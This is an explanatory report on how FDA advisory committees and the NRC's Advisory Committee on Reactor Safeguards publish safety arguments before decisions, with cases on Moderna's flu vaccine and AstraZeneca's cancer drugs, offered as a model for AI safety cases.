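# Publishing the argument before the decision: FDA advisory committees, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, and AI deployment

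## The two committees and what it means to publish before a decision

Pre-decision disclosure means publishing the argument and evidence for a decision while the decision can still change. Two United States regulators do this with safety arguments. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs, vaccines and medical devices, posts briefing documents on a product before a panel of outside experts meets to discuss it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear reactors, receives public letters from its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) before it rules on an application. Both agencies make the final decision themselves.

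Companies that develop AI models usually decide for themselves whether to release them. They publish their reasons at about the time of release, when an objection will usually come too late to affect it. This raises the question of whether they too should publish their reasons before they decide.

### Who decides and who advises

An advisory committee is a panel of outside experts that advises an agency in public but does not make the decision. In a recruitment notice of 30 September, the FDA (2026) described its committee members as physicians, researchers and biostatisticians, who sit with patient advocates and consumer representatives. They discuss the evidence on a product and often vote on questions from the FDA. The FDA calls the company seeking approval the sponsor.

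The FDA may consult an advisory committee, but often does not. According to Fierce Biotech's *Amenable FDA review bodes well for Moderna's mRNA flu shot* (2026), it tends to consult one for difficult or high-profile decisions, and it often follows the committee's vote but does not have to. On 30 April 2026, a panel met to consider two AstraZeneca cancer drugs. This was the first drug-related meeting in nine months, as McKenzie reported in *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*. The panel voted 6 to 3 against one drug and 7 to 1 in favour of the other, but the FDA still had to decide on both.

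NRC staff examine an application and write up their findings in a safety evaluation report. The ACRS gives a separate opinion, and the commissioners who head the agency then decide. According to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, the committee is independent of the staff and reports directly to the Commission, although the Commission also appoints its members. The law allows up to fifteen members, but the committee has worked with nine over the past year, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026).

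The NRC has less choice than the FDA about asking for advice. The U.S. Code section *License applications* requires the ACRS to review every application to build or operate a commercial power reactor. The committee's report becomes part of the application's record and is public, except for any classified information. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reduce the committee's functions to the minimum the law requires, which includes reviews of new reactors.

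### What the agencies must publish and what they may withhold

Both sets of experts work under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA), which requires each committee's membership to be fairly balanced in the points of view it represents. About 1,000 committees across the government work under the act in any given year, according to *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, a guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS).

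The U.S. Code's *Advisory committee procedures* (2022) requires an agency to announce each meeting in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and open it to the public. Interested persons may attend, speak or file statements, subject to reasonable rules. The agency must also let the public inspect the documents a committee receives or produces, including working papers, drafts and minutes. For example, the ACRS (2026) issued certified minutes of its 734th meeting, held on 8 and 9 April, to comply with the Act.

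Congress required public access to the documents until the committee ceases to exist but did not specify when access must begin. In its 2008 guidance for companies, *Advisory Committee Meetings*, the FDA interpreted this as a duty to publish before or at the time of the meeting, whenever practicable. The agency aims to post the papers at least two business days ahead. But releasing a paper as the meeting opens would also satisfy that interpretation, even though hardly anyone in the room would have read it.

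Public access is also subject to the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), under which anyone may request federal records. FOIA's exemptions let an agency withhold certain information, including trade secrets, confidential commercial information and material whose release would invade personal privacy. FDA committee members receive the complete papers, but the public version omits the exempt material, and members may not discuss it in open session.

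The FDA normally releases summaries of the safety and effectiveness data but withholds the raw data, meaning the complete set of individual case records. A statistician who reads the public version can therefore question the choice of analysis or the conclusion the sponsor draws from it, but cannot rerun the analysis.

An agency head may also close part of a meeting, but must give the reasons in writing. A committee may meet only if a designated federal officer calls the meeting or approves it in advance, so an outsider who wants a public review of a product cannot convene a committee.

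### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers and regulators use safety cases in nuclear power, aviation and other industries where failures can kill. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, proposed that developers of the most capable AI models should write them too, and divided a safety case into four parts:

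- the objectives, which state what "safe enough" means
- the arguments that the system meets those objectives
- the evidence for the arguments
- the scope, which fixes the conditions under which the arguments hold.

In their illustration, the objective is to keep the yearly probability that an AI system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The argument is that the system lacks the abilities it would need to cause such harm. The evidence is test results and reports from outside testers. The scope covers a particular way of giving users access, with particular safeguards, and limited later improvement. The developer has to write a new safety case if the system improves beyond that limit.

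The developer has to explain why the test results justify the conclusion, not just list the tests, and the reader assumes the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. This is useful to a critic, who can accept every test result and still object to an assumption that connects the results to the claim of safety.

In the usual sequence described by Buhl and colleagues, the developer writes the safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and then the decision-maker decides. The public has no part in this. A sponsor's briefing document and the NRC staff's safety evaluation report serve a similar purpose to a safety case, but the two American procedures make the argument public before the agency decides.

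Buhl and colleagues cited the objection that safety cases create a false sense of assurance, since an adequate one is hard to write and review. They also found little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. If review is the weak point, more readers might help, but only if they have the knowledge and time to find faults.

### Disclosure before and after a decision

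Both regulators' decisions also leave a public record, and much of the FDA's appears only after the decision. When the FDA approves a drug, it posts a file of its reviews. For medical devices, it posts notices of approval and denial, along with summaries of the safety and effectiveness data (FDA, 2022).

When the FDA decides not to approve an application, it tells the sponsor why in a complete response letter. These letters used to be harder for the public to see, although most of those about drugs the agency later approved were already in the review files (Wicks and Butler, *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy*, 2025). Letters about drugs still awaiting approval, or never approved, first became public in September 2025 (Wicks and Butler, *Radical Transparency, Act II*, 2025). The FDA released 89 of them and promised to publish new ones promptly. It suspended the practice in April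 2026 after a law firm petitioned on behalf of an unnamed drug company, then posted 14 more letters on 10 July (Fierce Biotech, *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters*, 2026).

Other companies can use these files to avoid the same mistakes, and investors can compare a company's account of a refusal with the FDA's. But readers cannot change the decision that a file explains. The timeline below shows when it becomes too late to change the decision on a drug that goes before a committee. The intervals come from the 2008 guidance and from the questions and answers that the FDA publishes about its meetings.

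| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Start | The sponsor applies and FDA staff begin their review |
| About 55 business days before the meeting | The FDA tells the sponsor that a committee will consider the product |
| At least 15 calendar days before | The FDA announces the meeting |
| Normally at least 2 business days before | The FDA posts the briefing documents |
| Day of the meeting | Members of the public speak; the committee discusses the product and votes |
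| After the meeting | The FDA weighs the advice. **Last moment at which an objection can change the result** |
| Decision | The FDA approves or refuses |
| After the decision | The FDA posts its review file for an approved drug, or may publish a refusal letter |

The public part of the meeting is normally an outsider's last chance to address the committee. After the meeting, the FDA can still change its mind until it decides, but the committee has finished its work.

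The public can have only two days to read the FDA's documents before an advisory committee votes. The FDA released its documents on Moderna's influenza vaccine on Tuesday 16 June 2026, for a committee vote on Thursday. They covered a trial with nearly 41,000 participants. FDA staff had found no major deficiencies in the evidence of effectiveness, but they asked the committee whether Moderna had tested its product against the right comparison vaccine for older people. Readers could see that question before the committee voted.

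A reactor project takes years. TerraPower, an American reactor developer, wants to build a sodium-cooled plant at Kemmerer, Wyoming. Power Magazine's *A Historic First* (2026) gives the dates, except for that of the committee's meeting, which comes from PolicyRisk's *ACRS Gears Up for Slimmed-Down Nuclear Plant Safety Review* (2025).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | TerraPower's subsidiary applies for a construction permit |
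| May 2024 | NRC staff accept the application and begin their review |
| 20 November 2025 | Date set for the ACRS to review the application |
| December 2025 | NRC staff issue their safety evaluation |
| Until 4 March 2026 | **Last moment at which an objection can change the result** |
| 4 March 2026 | The commissioners vote unanimously to authorise the permit |
| After construction, expected to end in February 2031 | The company plans to apply for an operating licence |

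Whether a document comes before or after the decision depends on which decision the critic hopes to change. The commissioners stressed that their vote on the permit did not approve the design, and the plant cannot run without an operating licence, which the ACRS must also review. An objection that came too late for the permit may therefore still be in time for the licence, although by then the company will have built the plant. The FDA can also consider a drug more than once. The most recent of the 14 letters it posted in July 2026 was its third refusal of one cancer treatment, and a critic who reads such a letter may be in time for the next application.

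The ACRS also publishes its advice on rules before they are final. In 2026 it wrote publicly to the NRC about five topics in a proposed plan to modernise reactor licensing, oversight and siting.

### When a decision is open to challenge

Early publication is only part of what a critic needs. A decision is open to challenge when it meets five conditions:

1. Outsiders can see the argument and the evidence.
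2. They have time to examine them.
3. They can put an objection to someone.
4. That person must answer.
5. The decision can still change.

Most of these are matters of degree. Redactions hide only part of a document from outsiders. The time outsiders need depends on how much there is to read. Two days may be enough for a short summary but would be of little use with TerraPower's 14,000-page application.

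The duty to answer objections is easy to overlook. FACA gives members of the public a right to speak or file a statement, but its section on committee procedures doesn't require a reply. An agency can answer an objection by rejecting it and explaining why, which lets other experts check its reasoning. If it only thanks the speaker, nobody can tell whether it considered the point.

The NRC also hears objections through contested proceedings, in which a presiding officer rules on a formal challenge to an application. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes newly revised rules that set firm deadlines for presiding officers' initial decisions in cases announced from 3 December 2026. A challenger must first persuade the NRC to admit the objection, but will then receive a ruling, which FACA does not guarantee to someone who speaks at a committee meeting.

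**Example – A water company publishes everything**

A water company wants to change the chemical it uses to disinfect a town's supply. Its board approves the change on Monday and has the old equipment dismantled by Wednesday. On Thursday evening the company posts a 400-page report on its website, with the full safety argument and every test result. The new treatment begins at six the next morning.

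A retired chemist in the town reads through the night and notices that the company ran its tests on new pipes, while many of the older houses have lead ones. She suspects that the new chemical will release the lead. The website has no address for comments, and the board does not meet in public. She calls customer service and an employee makes a note of the call, but nobody at the company has to reply.

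The company has hidden nothing, so outsiders can see the argument and the evidence, but the decision meets none of the other criteria. If the company had posted the same report a month before the vote, the chemist could have studied it while the board could still change its mind, but she would still have had nowhere to send her objection and no right to an answer.

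## How FDA briefing documents are prepared, redacted and posted

The FDA begins preparing for a committee meeting about eleven working weeks ahead. Its 2008 guidance sets out the steps from then until the briefing documents are posted, and applies to drugs, vaccines, medical devices and anything else that goes to one of its open committees. The agency can depart from the guidance, which is not binding. Sponsors have less freedom, because the FDA does not intend to give late papers to committee members before the meeting.

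For most products, committee members receive one paper from the sponsor and another from FDA staff. The FDA posts both at the same time, so a reader can compare the sponsor's account of a trial with the staff's. The agency adds a notice to the sponsor's paper that the statements are the sponsor's own and that the FDA has not yet reached a final view.

### The timetable

When the FDA notifies the sponsor of a meeting, it explains what the committee will focus on and may suggest what the sponsor's briefing document should cover. The deadline for submitting the document depends on whether the sponsor wants to keep any part of it from the public.

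| Business days before the meeting | If the sponsor wants to withhold something | If the sponsor releases everything |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | The FDA notifies the sponsor | The FDA notifies the sponsor |
| 42 | The sponsor submits a complete version and a redacted one | The sponsor is still writing |
| 34 | The FDA tells the sponsor whether it accepts the redactions | The sponsor is still writing |
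| 33 to 29 | They discuss any disagreement | The sponsor is still writing |
| 28 | The FDA gives its final decision, and the sponsor may add nothing new | The sponsor is still writing |
| 22 | The sponsor submits its final versions | The sponsor submits its paper |
| 21 to 14 | The FDA sends the complete papers to the members, and the public version of its own paper to the sponsor | The same |
| 13 to 9 | The sponsor raises any concerns about secrets in the FDA's paper | The same |
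| 7 | FDA staff send the public versions to the office that handles posting | The same |
| 2 at the latest | The FDA posts both papers | The same |

A sponsor that marks its whole briefing document as available for release gets 20 more business days to write it. The FDA can allow this because it only has to check the document for completeness and for information that would invade someone's privacy. It does not look for trade secrets, so the sponsor bears the risk of leaving one in by mistake.

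The extra weeks are valuable because a paper written too early may not address the issues the committee will discuss. At that stage, FDA staff are still reviewing the application and may not have settled what those issues should be.

This encourages openness and saves the FDA the work of redaction, but it doesn't give readers more time, because the FDA intends to post a fully releasable paper about a product on the same schedule as a redacted one. It tries to post papers sooner only when they contain no information of a kind that could be confidential, as with most discussions of general policy.

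The sponsor also sees the FDA staff's paper before the public does. The FDA sends it so that the sponsor can check for trade secrets, but the sponsor also learns what the staff think is wrong with its evidence. If the FDA posts the paper at the last permitted moment, the sponsor can start preparing its answers 12 to 19 business days before outsiders can read the criticism.

### What the public can read

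The FDA lists the kinds of information it normally releases and the kinds it normally withholds, but allows exceptions to both lists. The main items are:

| Normally public | Normally withheld |
|---|---|
| Summaries of safety and effectiveness data | The complete raw data |
| Summaries of adverse drug reactions | Failure rates of products |
| Trial protocols, which are the plans for how to run the trials | Manufacturing processes and quality control |
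| Statistical plans and analyses | Product formulas that are not on the label |
| A general description of how the product works | Technical details outside both the proposed label and the meeting's agenda |
| The uses, doses and warnings proposed for the label | Names of suppliers, lists of customers and production costs |

A sponsor that wants to withhold information the FDA normally releases must show that publication would probably cause the sponsor substantial competitive harm. Some of this information might count as confidential earlier in a product's development. The FDA releases it for a meeting because the committee often needs it to judge the product, and because sponsors routinely discuss it in public at that stage.

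A reader with both the trial protocol and the statistical analysis can check whether the company analysed its results as planned. But some of the withheld information matters for safety as well as business. A high failure rate or poor quality control could harm patients, and outsiders do not normally see those figures.

Committee members receive the complete papers. A regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Written submissions to an advisory committee* also lets them ask for more, including the raw data behind a summary. Neither the members nor the sponsor should discuss the withheld parts in open session, so if a member's doubts rest on confidential factory records, the audience will not hear the reason for them.

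The sponsor must explain in detail why each redaction qualifies for an exemption. The FDA suggests that the redacted copy show how much is missing, for example by noting that the sponsor has removed five pages.

**Example – A company wants to withhold three facts about an inhaler**

A company applies for approval of a new asthma inhaler. In the redacted version of its briefing document, it blacks out a table summarising the asthma attacks during its trial, the name of the firm that makes the valve, and the share of valves that fail in factory tests.

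The FDA refuses to withhold the table, because it summarises effectiveness data and the company has not shown that publication would help a competitor. The agency agrees to withhold the supplier's name. It would normally withhold the failure rate too, but the company plans to show that figure on a slide during the open session, so the company cannot reasonably claim that it is secret.

The company can now accept the decision, remove the disputed information from its paper, or ask a federal court to stop the FDA from releasing it. If the company removes the table from its paper, the committee members will not see it there either, but FDA staff still have the trial results and can include them in their own paper.

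If a sponsor goes to court, the FDA withholds the disputed information and may postpone the meeting until the matter is resolved. The timetable has no equivalent step for outsiders who think the FDA has withheld too much. They may first see the redactions two days before the meeting, and would then have to request the missing information under FOIA and receive it before the committee met.

### How the duty to publish grew

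A 1979 FDA regulation entitles the public to more time with meeting papers than the 2008 guidance gives. It requires the agency to release the papers to the public at the same time as it gives them to the committee, apart from any exempt material. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen objected when the FDA tried to change this rule in 2001. Its *Comments on FDA Proposed Changes to Disclosure of Information* said that, to the best of the group's knowledge, the agency had never followed the rule.

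The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, clarified the government's duty under FACA in *Food Chemical News v. Department of Health and Human Services* (1992). In February 1991, a committee advising the government on how the FDA operates discussed two drafts of a report. A reporter for a food safety newsletter had asked for the drafts beforehand, but the committee's executive director refused and referred requests to the department's Freedom of Information Office. The newsletter sued.

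The court ruled that an agency must make committee papers available before or on the day of the meeting whenever practicable. The public needs to file a FOIA request only for papers that the agency reasonably claims are exempt. The judges reasoned that opening a meeting had little point if the people attending could not follow the discussion. The General Services Administration (GSA), which oversees federal advisory committees, quotes the ruling in its advice to agencies. According to GSA's *Public Access to Records (FACA)*, an agency may not use FOIA procedures to delay releasing non-exempt papers for its own convenience.

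Public Citizen's Health Research Group also sued the FDA. Under the settlement, the FDA agreed to give the public access to briefing information before or on the day of any meeting that was not confidential, according to the Pink Sheet's *Public Citizen/FDA Settlement Will Speed Access To Advisory Committee Info*. Having to publish whatever its advisers received also gave the agency a reason to give them less. An FDA official said that it would ask its committees narrower questions, to reduce the amount of information from drug applications that it gave them.

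The FDA's *Disclosure of Materials Provided to Advisory Committees* (1999) adopted a policy of releasing briefing materials for drugs before or at the meeting, starting on 1 January 2000. The agency planned to do the same for biologics, which include vaccines and blood products, from 1 June 2001. Its draft guidance *Disclosing Information Provided to Advisory Committees* (2001) proposed sending members the complete papers by overnight mail 18 business days before a meeting and posting the public version only one business day before.

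The 1979 regulation did not fit this practice, and in January 2001 the FDA proposed changing it to require release "whenever practicable, before or at the time of the meeting". The FDA argued in *Public Hearing Before a Public Advisory Committee* (2001) that FACA did not require simultaneous release and that following the existing rule would harm the committees' work. It used a fast procedure under which the change would take effect unless someone raised a significant objection. The FDA (2001) withdrew the rule on 23 April because it received such objections.

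The agency could still have made the change through the ordinary procedure, but according to FindLaw, the old wording was still in the regulation in January 2025. On a plain reading, the public should receive the papers on the same day as the members. The FDA could reply that it must first remove exempt information, but that would not explain the wait for papers that contain none.

In February 2007, the FDA proposed doubling the lead time for posting briefing documents to at least two business days before a meeting, as reported in The Gray Sheet's *FDA Aims To Up Transparency By Making Panel Materials Public Sooner*. The final guidance took effect on 5 August 2008 and replaced separate drafts for drugs, biologics and medical devices. If unforeseen difficulties prevent the FDA from posting the documents in time, it can hand out printed copies at the meeting.

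### Moderna's influenza vaccine

The FDA at first refused to review Moderna's application for its influenza vaccine, mFlusiva, but then abruptly changed course (Alvarado, 2026, *FDA staff scrutinizes evidence supporting Moderna’s flu vaccine*). If it had not, the advisory committee would have had no application to discuss and the public would have had no briefing documents to read.

If the FDA followed the 2008 timetable for the committee's meeting on Thursday 18 June, it notified Moderna on about 1 April and sent the complete papers to the members between 19 and 29 May. Alvarado's article appeared just before noon on Tuesday 16 June, the day the FDA posted the public versions. A reader who learned of the documents from the article had that afternoon and all of Wednesday to study them before the meeting.

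Reporters disagreed about how serious the staff's criticisms were. Alvarado described the staff as sceptical about the evidence for the vaccine's benefits, while Fierce Biotech considered the review a good sign for Moderna. Readers could check both accounts against the documents.

The evidence differed by age group. Moderna (2026) compared mFlusiva, its vaccine, with a standard-dose vaccine in a large trial of adults aged 50 and over. Those who received mFlusiva had a 26.6 per cent lower risk of confirmed influenza-like illness. Another trial compared mFlusiva with a high-dose vaccine in 2,992 people aged 65 and over, but aimed mainly to measure their immune response. A stronger immune response suggests better protection, but does not show directly that fewer people fall ill.

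Moderna sought standard approval of its flu vaccine for people aged 50 to 64 and accelerated approval for those aged 65 and over, which would require it to confirm the benefit in a later study. The committee voted 9 to 0 that the benefits outweighed the risks in the younger group, and its vote for the older group was also unanimous. *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel* (Alvarado, 2026) reports that one member called the studies very well conducted and another found the data very convincing.

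The FDA approved the vaccine on 5 August, the date by which observers had expected a decision. It granted standard approval for the younger group and accelerated approval for the older one, as Moderna had requested. According to ConsumerAffairs' *FDA approves first mRNA flu vaccine for adults 50 and older*, the agency still saw some uncertainty about protection against the B/Victoria strain of the virus and about how well the vaccine would work in different seasons. Moderna must run a large study to confirm the benefit in older people.

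There is little sign that publication changed the outcome. Moderna was already seeking these two forms of approval when the committee voted, and the FDA granted both. A change in the agency's leadership may have mattered more. The commissioner and vaccine chief had left under pressure earlier in the year, amid controversies that included their handling of Moderna's application, according to The Straits Times' *US FDA approves first mRNA flu shot from Moderna* (2026). The acting commissioner has since tried to rebuild the industry's confidence.

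Publication did let outsiders check the decision. The staff's doubts were public seven weeks before the approval, so a critic could compare them with the committee's reasons and with what the FDA still required Moderna to prove.

### Weeks for the members, two days for the public

Under the 2008 timetable, committee members have roughly three to four weeks to read the briefing documents, while the public has two business days. In 2001, when the public had one day, Public Citizen argued that both should have the same time, because complex scientific information is no easier for outsiders to understand than for committee members. It was most concerned about the FDA staff's reviews, which it considered the only reliable independent account of a new drug because manufacturers control so much of the other information.

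Public Citizen asked the FDA to release those reviews at least 14 days before a meeting, or when the members received them. The FDA objected mainly that members need their papers as early as possible. If it had to release everything to the public at the same time, members would have to wait while staff removed confidential information, and would have less time to prepare.

Public Citizen replied that the reviews rarely contained anything exempt from disclosure. Summaries of safety and effectiveness data need no redaction, and staff could put their comments on manufacturing in a separate section that the FDA did not post. That would work when the confidential material is easy to separate, but it would help less if a safety concern depended on how the company made the product, because staff would have to discuss the two together.

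The FDA also wanted to avoid having sponsors and staff write their papers too early, when the issues for the meeting might not yet be clear. It gave this reason in its 2001 draft for biologics and repeated it in 2008. This is a reasonable objection to the 14-day request. Fourteen days is about ten business days, and at that point in the current timetable the FDA may still be discussing with the sponsor which parts of the staff's paper to withhold. To publish by then, it would have to finish that discussion sooner or start the process earlier.

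Public Citizen later made a more modest request in its *Comments at the FDA’s Public Meeting*, asking for the papers five to seven business days before a meeting. Neither of the FDA's objections has much force against this request. By then, the members have had their papers for at least a week and the redactions are complete, since FDA staff send the public versions for posting seven business days before the meeting.

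The FDA can then take up to five business days to post them. Neither the 2001 draft nor the 2008 guidance explains why this should take so long. Under the draft, staff already had to send the papers seven business days before the meeting, and the FDA kept that deadline when it moved the posting deadline from one day before the meeting to two. Preparing the files for the website presumably takes some of the time, but the FDA could probably post most papers several days sooner without asking anyone to write faster.

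Under Public Citizen's proposal, the FDA would have posted the documents for Moderna's vaccine between 9 and 11 June instead of on 16 June. A statistician could then have spent several days on the comparison between the two age groups and asked a colleague to check the work before the committee met.

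## What happens at an FDA committee meeting and how much the vote counts

At a meeting on a new product, the sponsor usually presents its evidence first and FDA staff follow. Committee members question both. Members of the public then speak, the committee discusses the FDA's questions, and the voting members vote and give their reasons. A committee can do all this in half a day, as the cancer drugs committee did twice on 30 April 2026.

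### From the presentations to the discussion

Most members serve for up to four years, but the FDA also appoints temporary members, such as experts in the topic under discussion, for a single meeting. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that half of the voting members at 88 drug meetings were temporary. The median meeting had 15 members. A committee may also have a nonvoting industry representative, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

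Members of the public speak in a session called the open public hearing. Anyone may ask to speak, and the FDA normally gives each speaker five to ten minutes (Gaffney, 2013, *FDA Re-Issues Final Guidance on Open Public Hearings, Following Unusual Process*). It can turn down a request that has nothing to do with the committee's work. The speakers' slides and papers go into the public record.

An outsider who finds a fault in the sponsor's analysis can explain it to experts who know the evidence. The FDA encourages committee members to ask the speakers questions but does not require it.

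Members discuss the question before they vote, and the FDA wants them to raise every important doubt during the discussion. FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) advises the chair to ask all members for their views, including those who cannot vote. The chair or an official should also explain the question and answer any queries about its meaning. Some meetings end without a vote; committees that discuss how to design a trial, for example, typically just give their opinions.

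### Why members vote at the same time

Committee members used to vote in turn. Susan Wood wrote on a public health blog that each member commented and voted after hearing the earlier votes. In August 2008 the FDA recommended that they all vote at once, by raising their hands, holding up cards or casting written votes.

The FDA worried that early votes could create momentum, especially in front of a passionate audience. It cited economists' research on herd behaviour, in which people follow those who chose before them. Comments made during the vote could also sway the remaining members or change how they understood the question, so that members would no longer all be voting on the same question.

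**Example – Nine members vote on a heart drug**

After a morning of discussion, four members of a committee think the FDA should approve a new heart drug and five think it should not, though two of those five are unsure. The chair asks for votes in turn, starting at the end of the table where three of the drug's supporters sit. All three vote yes and praise the trial.

The fourth member is one of the two who are unsure. She had meant to vote no because of a pattern of liver injuries, but decides the others must know something she does not, and votes yes. The other unsure member hears four votes in favour and does the same. The committee supports the drug by 6 to 3.

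If the members had all held up their cards at the same moment, they would have voted 5 to 4 against, and the FDA would have learned that most of the committee had doubts.

Members can still influence one another during the discussion, but colleagues who disagree can reply. The FDA rejects secret ballots because it wants to link each opinion to the expert who holds it. Soon after the vote, an official reads out the names and votes, and members may explain their choices. A reader of the transcript can therefore see whether someone who voted yes had reservations.

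### Two cancer drugs on 30 April 2026

The morning session concerned camizestrant, a pill for a common type of advanced breast cancer. Patients often take an aromatase inhibitor with a second drug, but some tumours develop a mutation that makes them resistant to the inhibitor. Doctors normally change the treatment when the disease gets worse. AstraZeneca tested whether they should instead switch patients to camizestrant as soon as a blood test finds the mutation.

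In the trial, the median time before patients' disease got worse or they died was 16.0 months for those who switched early and 9.2 months for those who did not, according to AstraZeneca's *ETCAMAH® (camizestrant) in combination with a CDK4/6 inhibitor approved in the US*. The FDA asked the committee whether this was a clinically meaningful benefit, and the committee voted 6 to 3 that AstraZeneca had not shown one.

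The panel objected mainly that the trial had not shown that patients lived longer. Harpreet Singh, a former FDA cancer regulator who attended the meeting, told McKenzie that members became "really fixated" on survival, although both the FDA and the company had made clear that the trial could not reliably detect a survival difference. She would have voted yes, as the acting chair did.

The members still had a reason to ask about survival. Patients who stayed on the old treatment could change drugs when their disease got worse. If they then did as well as the patients who switched early, switching early would have provided the next treatment sooner without improving the final result. A longer time before the disease first worsened could not show whether this was the case.

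In the afternoon the committee considered Truqap for a form of prostate cancer and voted 7 to 1 in favour, with one abstention, according to AstraZeneca's *TRUQAP® (capivasertib) recommended by FDA Advisory Committee*. Truqap had not yet been shown to prolong life either, and its effect on progression looked smaller (33.2 months against 25.7, a 19 per cent lower risk). But the trial compared adding Truqap to standard treatment with adding a placebo, so the panel did not have to judge a new rule for when to switch drugs.

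The FDA approved Truqap for this use, as AstraZeneca's *TRUQAP® (capivasertib) combination approved in the US* announced. For camizestrant, the FDA asked the company for further analyses after the vote and extended its deadline to review them, according to AstraZeneca's *US FDA decision date on camizestrant extended* (2026). The new material, which the committee did not have when it voted, linked the disappearance of tumour DNA from patients' blood to their longer-term results.

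On 4 September the FDA approved camizestrant against the committee's vote, but gave it only accelerated approval. The FDA (2026) acknowledged that nobody had yet confirmed whether switching at this earlier point produced a clinically meaningful benefit, which was the question the committee had voted on in April. The agency shared much of the committee's doubt but decided that patients could have the drug while AstraZeneca carried out the further studies required to settle the question.

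The survival results remain uncertain. AstraZeneca now estimates that early switching lowers the risk of death by 13 per cent, but the data are compatible with anything from a 43 per cent reduction to a 30 per cent increase.

### How often the FDA follows the vote

Several groups have compared committee votes with what the FDA did next. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) has the largest sample and covers drugs, devices and other medical products. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers only drugs but follows them for longer. The investment bank Jefferies counted the 2025 votes, and BioSpace reported the results in *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*.

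| Source | Votes compared | When the FDA's action was checked | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 376, from 2008 to 2015 | Within a year | 78% |
| Daval and colleagues | 298, from 2010 to 2021 | 30 November 2022 | 88% |
| Chaudhry and colleagues | 88, from 2017 to 2021 | Within a year | 85% |
| Jefferies, in BioSpace | 7, from 2025 | Start of January 2026 | 57% |

The two largest studies seem to conflict on whether the FDA or its advisers are stricter. Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA was more restrictive than its advisers in 62 of 83 disagreements. Daval and colleagues found that the FDA more often approved a drug its advisers had opposed than refused one they had supported.

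Most of this difference comes from how long the researchers waited. The table below uses Daval and colleagues' figures for new drugs.

| Committee's vote | FDA's position after one year | FDA's position by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | Approved 127 of 149 (85%) | Approved 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against | Had not approved 58 of 66 (88%) | Had not approved 40 of 60 (67%) |

The later column leaves out eight votes that the committees replaced at a second meeting. Over time the FDA approved more drugs after both kinds of vote, which raised its agreement with favourable votes and lowered it with unfavourable ones. The median approval came 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. A company can run another trial in 700 days, so an approval that late may rest on evidence the committee never saw.

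The FDA seldom asked the committee to look at that evidence. It held second votes on only eight drugs. Six of these had lost the first vote, and all six won the second.

Advice about the safety of products already on the market had less immediate effect. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) reports that the FDA and its advisers disagreed in 13 of the 27 safety cases that Zhang and colleagues examined. In 12 of the 13, the agency did not take the recommended step within a year. Daval and colleagues found only three disagreements in 26 such cases, but they studied a different period, left out devices and allowed the agency more time to act.

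Jefferies found that the FDA disagreed with its advisory committees in three of seven decisions in 2025, or 43 per cent, but seven decisions are too few to show a trend. The FDA approved two cancer drugs, Zusduri and Blenrep, after unfavourable votes and rejected one other product after a favourable vote. Jefferies put the rate of disagreement in 2020 to 2024 at 16 per cent. If that rate had continued, chance alone would produce three or more disagreements in seven decisions about 9 per cent of the time. That is unusual enough to watch, but one fewer disagreement would have brought the 2025 rate down to 29 per cent.

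### Why agreement does not prove influence

A committee's vote can match the FDA's decision without having influenced it. Committee members and FDA staff read about the same trials, often in the staff's own summary, and may reach the same conclusion. Daval and colleagues offered this as one possible explanation for their results. Another was that the advisers persuaded the agency. The FDA may also arrange a meeting in a way that favours the decision it already wants.

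Most products that go to a committee are difficult or high-profile, so the figures do not show what would happen if the FDA consulted committees on every product. In a difficult case the staff may be undecided, which gives the committee more room to influence them. But the agency may also have already decided and want outside support for an unpopular decision. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of earlier research, interprets Daval and colleagues' findings roughly this way, as a sign that the FDA uses committees to gain public legitimacy.

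The staff do not always agree among themselves either. MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration*, read the review files of 174 new drugs approved from 2011 to 2015 and found a recorded disagreement in 42. In 12 of them, officials disagreed about whether to approve the drug. A committee's advice might settle such a dispute, although the study did not examine whether committees had discussed these disagreements.

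Disagreement between the vote and the FDA's decision is an equally poor guide to the committee's influence. The studies would count the camizestrant vote as one the FDA ignored. Yet after that vote the agency delayed its decision, asked for more analyses and approved the drug on condition that the company confirm the benefit. The committee may have strongly influenced these steps, but the staff had questioned the trial's design before the vote and might have done the same without a meeting.

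The FDA can ask a sponsor for more information and postpone its decision, but committee members have to vote on the evidence in front of them, as BioWorld (2019) explained in its account of Zhang and colleagues' study. Some disagreements between the agency and its committees may therefore reflect the FDA's extra time more than a difference in judgement.

To measure the vote's influence, a researcher would need to know what FDA staff thought before the meeting, which the published briefing documents partly show. If the staff criticised a drug, the committee supported it and the FDA then approved it without new data, the vote probably mattered. Daval and colleagues compared the votes only with the final decisions.

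### Who speaks at the public hearing

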